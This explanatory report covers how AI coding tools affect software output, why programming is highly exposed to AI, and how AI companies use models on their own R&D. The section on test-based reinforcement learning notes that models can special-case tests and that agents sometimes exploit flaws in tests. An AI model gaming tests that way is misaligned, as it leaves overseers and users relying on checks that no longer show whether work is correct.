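Use of new apps did not grow with their supply. The researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed about level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome's, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

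The researchers conclude that the extra apps brought users little. They rule out new hits and many small successes, since either would have raised total use. Because so many of the new apps are almost invisible, the researchers also rule out the possibility that people switched to apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. That last conclusion is premature, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number that finds an audience still grows by a third.

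The flat totals have two main explanations. The additional apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to produce something publishable but not to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention and a store's search page can show only so many results. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is right. Three months is also a short time for a new app to attract users, and ratings are a rough guide to how much people value a free app.

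Books seem to have turned out differently. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that the number of new titles on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Still, many niche books with small readerships together benefited readers.

### The bottleneck as a formula

A bottleneck is the stage of work that limits total output when other stages get faster. How much it limits output depends on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so a team with ten pull requests and time to review six can merge only six. Above 1, enough extra code could in principle make up for having hardly any reviewers. Between zero and 1, extra code helps a little, but the benefit soon runs out.

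Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25 for software. As an illustration, suppose that a company's finished software, *Y*, depends equally on what AI produces, *a*, and on human effort, *h*:

*Y* = (0.5*a*⁻³ + 0.5*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (*σ* − 1)/*σ* when *σ* = 0.25. Human effort stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1, so *Y* starts at 1.

| AI output (*a*) | Finished software (*Y*) | Gain |
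|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 8 | 1.26 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 26% |

When *a* doubles, the bracket becomes 0.5 × ⅛ + 0.5 = 0.5625, which gives a *Y* of 1.21. As *a* keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero and leaves only the 0.5 from human effort, so *Y* can never exceed the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The first doubling of AI output brings most of the possible gain, and doublings after the third add almost nothing.

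The limit depends heavily on *σ*. With the same equal weights, unlimited AI output would double the amount of finished software if *σ* were 0.5 and increase it eightfold if *σ* were 0.75. If *σ* were 1 or above, there would be no limit.

The researchers' full model chains six stages together: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs in a release. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the new effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor

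*G* = (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output. The result, *G*, becomes the next stage's *A*, and the gain shrinks at each stage.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the two unknowns, *θ* and *σ*, using only the results for autocomplete, because it helps at a single stage. They entered its 228% rise in lines of code at the first stage and looked for the values that best reproduced the smaller rises at the five later stages. The best fit was a *θ* of about 0.75 and a *σ* of about 0.25. With these values, the formula gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% they observed, and it would still give only about 9% if the supply of code were unlimited.

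Interactive agents did better than that, with 20% more releases. If they only produced code, the formula would also predict about 32% more commits, but commits rose by 109%. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that agents help directly at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

The exact value of 0.25 deserves little weight. It comes from fitting two numbers, assumed to be the same at every stage, to five results for a tool from 2022. GitHub Pro, which contains no AI, shows a similar decline, from 179% more lines to 14% more commits and 8% more releases. Part of the drop attributed to human bottlenecks in the model may therefore result from how output is measured. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive. Independent evidence for a bottleneck comes from inside companies, where researchers can observe the review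 stage directly.

### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, such as commits and calendar meetings, by some 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data also include records from Jira, a widely used task-tracking program, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code until it was in use.

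Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing is partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others. The comparison would be misleading if firms that were about to grow also adopted AI tools sooner.

| Change after a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
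|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and features | No significant change | No significant change |

"Assistants" here means autocomplete and chat tools. Only one of their three effects on code, the effect on commits, is statistically significant. For agents, all three effects are significant.

The study measures finished work by counting issues and "epics". An issue, such as the accountant's request for a spreadsheet, counts once the code is in use. An epic is a whole project or feature made up of many issues, such as a new accounting section for the shop. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were small enough to be chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%. The study therefore shows that finished work grew much less than code, but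 not that it failed to grow.

Chen and Stratton found no sign that engineers with agents take on bigger issues, which would have meant that the same number of issues represented more work. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, then checked whether the average had changed.

Chen and Stratton trace the lost gain from agents to code review. After adoption, reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This suggests that there is more code to check and that each piece needs more checking. In the model they built to explain their results, AI affects both the speed of coding and the quality of what reaches the next stage, so a tool that speeds up the author can slow down the reviewer. At the shop, an agent might write the spreadsheet feature in ten minutes, but a reviewer who sends it back twice could use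 up much of the time the agent saved.

The study found no significant effect on employment either. For all staff at firms that adopted agents, the estimate is based on LinkedIn profiles and rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers, it is based on the number of people active in Jellyfish's data and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A typical firm with 100 engineers could therefore have lost ten of them because of AI without the study detecting it.

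In November, Chen and Stratton updated the paper with data up to August 2026. The new version covers 445 million events at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that engineers were producing code faster than they could read it. He writes that the update supports this but disproves another of his claims.

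### Why one study finds much larger effects

Interactive agents raised commits by 109% in the GitHub study, while agents raised them by 20% in the company study. Most of the gap probably comes from whose commits each study counted. Demirer and colleagues measured individuals who had started using a tool. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms that had adopted one, including engineers who rarely opened it, which they give as the likely reason for their lower figures. In an earlier post on Jellyfish's site, they counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If a quarter of a firm's engineers use an agent and double their commits, the firm's average rises by only 25%.

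The people studied also differ. The GitHub study includes many occasional programmers, whose output can easily double, and gives them the same weight as full-time professionals. People who choose to adopt an agent are also likely to be keener, and have more work waiting for it, than people whose employer bought a licence. And someone working alone on a public project can publish whenever they like, while an engineer at a company usually has to wait for a colleague's approval.

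The results for finished work are closer together. Interactive agents raised releases on GitHub by 20%, and the company study rules out an increase of more than 12%. The two studies use different measures, and the check with Docker suggests that the 20% may be too high. In both studies, finished output rose by much less than code.

### What neither study can see

An engineer who saves an hour may spend it improving the same feature, which neither study would record as extra output. Jellyfish suggests that some of the gain goes into additional testing, more careful reviews and repairs to old code. Its research found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average, some of which may be useful tests and documentation, and some of which may be padding. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The revisions in the company study show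 what reviewers objected to before a change went in, but not how well the finished product worked.

A second gap is software that never reaches the public. The GitHub study leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, which are a large part of the industry. The company study includes such work if the firm tracks it in Jira. Neither would count a small program that the shop's accountant asked an agent to write to check invoices and kept on one computer. AI may have increased this kind of software more than any other, because it needs no review or release, though much of it is probably worth little.

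Neither study directly measures value to users. A closed issue counts the same whether it fixes a spelling mistake or lets customers pay by phone. Adjusting for how long an issue was predicted to take accounts for its size but not its importance. According to a Jellyfish post about a preliminary version of the company study, many companies use AI for low-risk work, such as old bug reports, and keep it away from the features customers care about most. The post reports no visible shift towards more valuable work.

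### How the bottleneck could loosen

Better models could reduce the need for checking. An engineer might then review five of an agent's pull requests an hour instead of three. Apart from the November update to the company study, both studies' coding data end in March 2026, so they cover only a few months of the more reliable agents that arrived in late 2025 and none of the models released after March.

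A tool's effect on releases also depends on which stage of the process it improves. In the six-stage model, a gain shrinks at each later stage, so a modest improvement near the end can raise releases more than a huge one at the start. With the estimated values, a tool that raised output at the second-last stage by 30% would raise releases by about 19%, compared with about 9% from unlimited code. The three generations of tools have been moving toward the later stages, from suggesting lines to opening pull requests. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of these stages.

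Companies can also reorganise without waiting for better models. The 26% limit in the illustration applies only while human effort at the later stages stays the same. Suppose AI output has risen eightfold and the company moves its former coders to reviewing, testing and releasing, which doubles *h*. *Y* then rises from 1.26 to about 2.5, a much larger gain than the eightfold rise in AI output produced. The gain would be smaller if the coders were less skilled at their new work or had to learn it first.

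In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports similar advice from Demirer, who recommends making teams smaller, because small teams spend less effort on coordination, and retraining coders or hiring so that more people merge, release and maintain software. Companies could also use AI to summarise meetings and shorten approvals. The GitHub study did not test any of these changes. Smaller teams would help only if the people who leave them move to the stages that are short of people, because a company that just cut staff would have fewer reviewers for the same large volume of code.

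Removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Even if agents could do all of the shop's reviewing, the engineers would still need the accountant to explain what the spreadsheet is for, try it out, and report what is wrong with it. The accountant can do that for only a few new features a month.

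## Why is programming more exposed to AI than most other work?

Programmers work with text on a computer, and software can check much of what they write within seconds. They also took up AI tools early. Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation in the United States in a ranking Anthropic published in March 2026, which is based on actual use of AI. Their exact rank depends on how official statistics divide up software jobs and whose usage data the researchers count. The evidence that programming is among the most exposed occupations is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rank.

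### Rating tasks by what AI could do

Most exposure studies start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 1,000 occupations. A programmer's tasks include correcting errors, doing trial runs and writing manuals. Researchers rate each task and average the ratings to get the occupation's exposure.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rating rules that many later studies use. A task is directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It is partly exposed if the same saving would need extra software built around the model. The most widely used version of the score counts partly exposed tasks at half weight:

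theoretical exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share partly exposed

Tasks that are central to an occupation count double toward its exposure. The average occupation's exposure was about 30%, based on the human raters' scores. Occupations that depend on programming or writing skills scored higher, and those that depend on science or critical thinking scored lower.

The half weight allows for the cost of building the extra software. Companies have since built a lot of this software for programming, including the harnesses around coding agents, so the 2023 scores probably understate what AI can now do for programmers.

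The ratings also depend on the raters' judgment, and the people who scored the tasks knew language models well but had little experience of most of the occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that applied the same rules with three newer AI models as raters. Average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6. Scores varied most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, but were stable for purely language-based work.

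### Counting what people use AI for

Another approach is to look at what people ask AI to do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. For example, someone who asks why a program crashes wants to repair it, while the AI may explain the fault.

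An occupation's score adds up its activities:

*score* = Σ *u* × *c* × *s* × *w*

Here *u* is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The term *c* is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, and *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight *w* reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. The final score averages the results for users' goals and the AI's actions.

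Computer occupations scored 0.29, twelfth among the detailed groups. Media and communication workers came first with 0.38, and hotel porters and concierges scored 0.30. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, suspect that computer occupations ranked this low because Copilot was part of a search engine, so many people used it to look things up. The data also predate the spread of coding agents.

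### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combines theoretical ratings with usage data. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the task lists of about 800 occupations from O\*NET.
2. Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as directly or partly exposed.
3. Match them with Claude's traffic, which includes both chats and requests that other companies' software sends automatically. A task counts as covered if enough work-related use appears.
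4. Give automated use full weight, and use that helps a person half weight.
5. Average the results over the occupation's tasks, weighted by how much working time each takes.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop had just four tasks. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Use of Claude | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a specification | 40% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
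| Correct errors | 30% | 1 | Helps a person | 0.5 |
| Monitor the live shop | 10% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Settle requirements with the accountant | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

Weighted by time, theoretical exposure is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05, or 75%. Observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.15, or 55%.

Computer programmers had an observed AI exposure of 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for customer service representatives and 67.1% for data entry workers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. About 30% of US workers, such as cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%.

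Anthropic attributes such gaps to the limits of current models, legal restrictions, and the need for special software and for people to check the results. But the counting rules also widen the gap. An occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but always as a helper, would score 50%, and work done with Copilot or Codex doesn't count.

For programmers to reach 74.5%, tasks making up at least 49% of their working time must count as automated, if mixed use counts in proportion. This doesn't mean AI does half of their work, because a task can get full weight when enough Claude users delegate it, even if most programmers still do it themselves.

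### Programmers and developers

US statistics treat "computer programmer" and "software developer" as separate occupations. Programmers write and test code "from specifications drawn up by software and web developers", according to O\*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*. Developers find out what users need, design the software and plan how its parts will work together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* states that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". By these definitions, the engineer at the online shop does a developer's work when asking the accountant about refunded orders and a programmer's work when typing the code.

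The most exposed occupation, computer programmers, is therefore a small one whose official task list is full of coding. The United States had 121,200 programmers in 2024 and about 1.7 million software developers in 2025. For the two combined to rank above customer service representatives, developers alone would have to score almost 70% on exposure. That seems unlikely, because developers are a large part of the computing and mathematical group, which averages 33%.

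The official task list may also understate how much developers code. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the list to estimate how important programming is to developers' work and got a fairly low value. They set that estimate aside because developers themselves report a lot of hands-on coding. Surveys of engineers' time suggest a middle position, in which most developers write code but spend well under half of the week on it.

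### Plenty of examples to learn from

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. Public code is unusually useful training material because a repository often includes the requests for changes, the changes themselves, the tests and the reviewers' comments, as well as the finished program. Lawyers and architects also revise their work, but most of their drafts are private.

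OpenAI found that models had seen some SWE-bench problems in training, which confirms that they learn from the open-source projects those problems come from. A few cases also suggest that the number of examples matters. Agents did well when one developer switched to the widely used React library, but badly in the small robotics trial.

Abundant text can't fully explain why programming is more exposed, because there is even more ordinary prose than code. Writers and translators were among the ten most exposed occupations in the 2024 Copilot data. By the time of Anthropic's study, programmers had agents that could run a program and correct it, but writers had no equivalent way to test an article.

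### How tests train a model

After the first stage of training, AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Every attempt needs a score. Programming tasks are often verifiable, so a computer can supply the score by running tests. Training on the shop's comma fault might work like this:

1. The company sets up the repair like a SWE-bench Verified problem, with the old code, the issue and a set of tests.
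2. The model attempts the repair eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. Suppose two attempts succeed.
4. The average score is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below.
5. The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The choices made in the successful attempts become more likely, and those made in the failures less likely.
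6. The cycle repeats with many thousands of other tasks.

This is a common version of the method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar process for its model R1, which received rewards on programming problems when its code passed predefined tests.

If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Companies therefore need many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Software projects provide them, since any fixed bug with a good test can become a training task. Training a model to judge what the accountant would find useful is much slower, because a person may have to assess each attempt, and two people may disagree.

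The score depends only on what the tests check. A model that added a special rule for "Smith, Jones and Sons" could get the same score of 1 as a model that handled every comma correctly. This may be one reason agents sometimes exploit flaws in tests, and why working code can still be insecure.

The evidence that this training drives exposure is mostly indirect. Models do better on checkable tasks than on tasks that need judgement, which is consistent with the idea. But customer service representatives scored 70.1% for exposure, and their work has nothing like a set of software tests. Automatic checking probably better explains why agents can complete long programming tasks than why programmers top the exposure ranking, which doesn't account for task length.

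### Fewer obstacles to using AI

Mistakes in code are often easy to correct before release. A team can reject a faulty pull request or revert a commit, so an agent's failed attempt may waste only some computing time and a reviewer's attention. In the survey behind O\*NET OnLine's entry, 40% of programmers said their decisions had only minor results for colleagues or the company. By contrast, Anthropic had not observed Claude authorising drug refills, a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed. Programming loses some of this advantage once software is in use, because reverting the shop's insecure download page wouldn't recover addresses that a stranger had already copied.

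Programming is also digital from start to finish. An agent can open the same files and run the same commands as an engineer, without a camera or a robot arm. People in the other two occupations in Anthropic's top three also work mainly at a screen. But AI can't necessarily do a job just because a person can do it from home. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real remote work, leading agents completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably in 2025, as Lund and colleagues report, though models have improved a great deal since then.

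The lack of a licence requirement is a weaker explanation for programming's exposure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a bachelor's degree as the typical requirement for developers and mentions no licence, while in law, Anthropic lists representing clients in court as a task AI can't do. But cooks don't usually need a professional licence either, and their exposure is zero, so the absence of a licence requirement removes an obstacle to using AI without making AI useful. Some software, such as flight controls, also needs official approval whoever writes it.

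Programmers also had a head start. GitHub released Copilot five months before ChatGPT, and the people who build AI models could test a coding tool on their own work. Anthropic's research on how Claude's use spreads fits this account, in that early adopters favour valuable specialised uses such as coding, while later ones bring a wider range of tasks. This evidence covers the first users, who may not have been the first buyers. Other occupations should catch up as they adopt AI if the head start explains much of programming's lead, but the lead should last longer if automatic checking matters more. No study here separates the causes well enough to show which matters most.

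### Does Claude's popularity with programmers distort the ranking?

Anthropic sells a coding agent, and programmers are a large part of its market. Coding made up about 44% of the requests that other software sent to Claude and 36% of chats with Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Crane and Soto cite a much lower figure for ChatGPT, where 4.2% of messages on consumer plans in 2024 and 2025 concerned programming. A different occupation might well rank first in another company's data.

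Anthropic's method limits this bias because once a task passes the minimum amount of use, further use doesn't count. The bias could still affect occupations whose workers prefer other AI tools, since their tasks may not reach the minimum in Claude's data.

Comparisons with other measures support the more modest claim that coding is among the most exposed work. Crane and Soto identified the most exposed fifth of US employment under two measures, one from Eloundou and colleagues and an earlier one from Anthropic. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other, but each group included more than 98% of workers in coding occupations. Surveys that don't depend on Claude's data also find that computing and mathematical workers have some of the highest rates of AI use.

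In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which classifies occupations by combining five measures. It puts 206 occupations, including web developers, in the "very high" category, according to TechInformed. The bureau warns that the categories do not forecast job losses.

Three of the five measures depend on Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 rules for rating tasks, so a mistake in those rules could affect all three. One is their own set of ratings, another applies their rules with a different AI model, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that their ratings allow. The other two are the Microsoft study and a 2020 survey that linked types of AI to human abilities.

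### What a list of tasks leaves out

All these measures treat a job as a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if most jobs can't be divided this way. The official list for programmers includes consulting managers and coordinating colleagues, but it is harder to list the knowledge of why the shop's code is written as it is, or the responsibility for a leak of customers' addresses.

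The weights also don't show whether the rest of the work can proceed without a particular task. Eloundou and colleagues count central tasks double, and Anthropic weights tasks by time. Suppose an engineer spends two minutes deciding who may download the accountant's file and two hours building the feature. The decision is less than 2% of the work when weighted by time, but getting it wrong could make the whole feature unusable.

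Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index weighted tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them, which changed the ranking of occupations. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry workers and database architects, among others.

How much time AI saves also depends on the order of a job's steps. Lund and colleagues describe a model by Demirer, Horton and others in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps. If two jobs each have six equal steps and AI can do three of them, both have an exposure of 50%. When the three steps are next to each other, a person can hand over and check the work once. When they alternate with human steps, the person has to do this three times, which may take more time than the AI saves. Programming has an unusually long run of steps that AI can do, since an agent can repeat its loop many times before anyone needs to look at the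 result.

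## Why are the engineers who build AI tools among the most exposed?

Engineers at AI companies are probably more exposed than most other engineers, because they do similar work with newer models and far more computing power. At several of these companies, AI writes most of the code, while people still choose most of the goals. But nearly all the figures come from the companies, and nobody has compared these engineers with similar ones elsewhere, so the evidence supports ranking them among the most exposed but doesn't show that they are the most exposed of all.

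The argument for their exposure has five steps:

1. Building AI consists largely of programming and of experiments with measurable results, which agents do well.
2. The builders can use the strongest models before release, with few limits on cost.
3. Their companies try out new models on the builders' own tasks.
4. Their employers aim to automate AI research and development.
5. Their time is scarce and costly, so an employer gains more by automating an hour of their work than an hour of most other people's.

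### How much of the work suits agents?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model would be better at arithmetic if its training text contained more worked examples. The engineer writes code to prepare the new text, trains a small model on it, watches the run for failures and compares the test scores with the old ones. A computer can check most of these steps, but it can't easily check whether the idea was worth a week of computing time.

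Agents are uneven at such work, according to OpenAI's figures from November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This may be partly because AI companies keep much of this code secret, so models have few examples to learn from. Some of the builders' engineering is therefore probably harder for agents than the online shop's.

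### Early access and large budgets

Staff at AI companies often use a model before customers can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude, charts the model Mythos Preview separately under "internal access" and after its release. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, argues that such a head start could compound if the early work helps improve the next model.

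The length of the head start matters because models improve quickly. In METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months. If unreleased models follow that trend, a model two months ahead of the public ones has a time horizon about 1.5 times as long. The advantage is temporary, since other engineers get the same model soon afterwards.

Not every engineer who builds AI tools can use the best one. Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, and only some employees of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, may use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* adds that this exception reportedly caused friction among staff.

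The evidence for the large budgets is better, at least at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there was using over $600 of computing a day to run agents, and Udinmwen puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. METR paid the experienced developers in its 2025 trial $150 an hour. At that rate, $600 would buy four hours of a person's work and $23,000 about 150.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agent use at the company is growing faster among researchers than on other teams. This is one of the few direct comparisons between people who build AI and their colleagues. But it covers researchers rather than engineers in general, and the amount of use doesn't show what share of their tasks the agents do.

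### Do testing, ambition and cost matter?

Anthropic tests every new model on a small version of its own researchers' work by having it speed up the code that trains an AI model. It also tracks how often Claude succeeds in employees' sessions, so staff learn early which tasks they can hand over. It is less clear that this testing makes the models better at the builders' work than at other programming. Customers get the same models, and AI companies also train and test them on bugs from ordinary public projects.

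AI companies are open about their aim of automating AI research. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its intermediate goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have the full automated researcher by March 2028. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, credits part of the company's recent progress to AI that helps build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

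TechSpot reports that Meta set AI targets for its engineering teams, and wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Such targets can make people use the tools more, which raises observed exposure even if the tools stay the same. They also make usage figures harder to interpret, because some people will use an agent just to meet the target.

Engineers' high salaries plausibly give companies a reason to automate their work, but don't by themselves make that work easier to automate. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. An experienced engineer costs far more, although an hour of an agent's work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's. When engineers are scarce, employers also have a reason to keep the ones they have. A company that can't hire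 enough of them will automate as many of their tasks as possible and give them other work, so the high cost of engineers' time is a better reason to expect AI to take over their tasks than to expect them to lose their jobs.

### Anthropic's measurements of June 2026

*When AI builds itself* contains the fullest published account of what AI does inside one of these companies. Its main measures are:

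| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Share of lines in production code that it could attribute to Claude |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judged each session |
| Speed-up of training code | About 3x, May 2025 | About 52x, April 2026 | Running time, provided the code passed correctness checks |
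| Better next research step than the person's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | A Claude model compared the two suggestions |

The share of code written by Claude is the easiest of these figures to misread. Anthropic believes 80% is conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have claimed 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. An engineer might spend an hour working out how a training job should recover from a crash, then have Claude write 300 lines in five minutes. All 300 lines would count as Claude's, and the engineer's hour wouldn't be counted.

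In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate very low-value code with little effort. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

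The success rate comes closer to measuring whole tasks. Anthropic sorted its employees' Claude Code sessions by difficulty. In the hardest group, the problem wasn't clearly specified and the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. Few cases of incident repair are documented, and this one may not be typical because Anthropic chose it as an example.

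The 76% could be too high. Over six months, engineers may have learned which problems Claude can solve and given it more of those. A session without corrections may also contain an error that nobody noticed, and the judge was another Claude model. But engineers may have handed over harder problems as the models improved, which would make the real progress larger. Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

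### Experiments and research judgement

The optimisation test has an objective score, since a computer can time the code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. But people and models started from the same code, so the comparison is fair. The result agrees with METR's results on optimisation tasks.

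Choosing what to do next is a harder test. Anthropic searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had followed a direction that turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models suggested a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged Opus 4.5's step better in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

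This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's, so only the researcher's could have visibly failed. As a check, Anthropic repeated the comparison at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If strong and bad choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would win roughly 42% of the time overall, but the real proportions are unknown.

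Anthropic uses the 129 moments mainly to compare models, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

In the 800-hour experiment, agents went further and designed a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97%. Once people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, the agents could do nearly all the remaining work, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

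Claude has also taken over part of the checking. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge, looking for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed all of these bugs. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

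### What Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, for an earlier study called *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined records of how staff used Claude Code. On average, those surveyed estimated that their use of Claude had risen from 28% of their work a year earlier to about 60%, and that their productivity gain from it had risen from 20% to 50%.

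Yet more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most of their exposure was to augmentation. They also said they would not have done 27% of their work with Claude without it, including small tools and tidying that nobody had had time for.

By March 2026, the median estimate had risen much further. Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work people do only because AI makes it easy. The answers could still be wrong if people misjudged their own speed, as METR's developers did in 2025.

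Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an outside group, doubts the figure and calls for more credible measurements. The two polls also had different questions and respondents, so the rise from 1.5 times to four can't be used as a growth rate.

### 90% of the code, 26% of the research

Anthropic has since published higher figures. In its August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code it merges. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of its September code contributions at over 90%, according to Infobae. A filing is somewhat more reliable than a blog post because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors. But "code contributions" may not mean the same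 as the merged lines in the June account, so the ten-point difference may not be growth.

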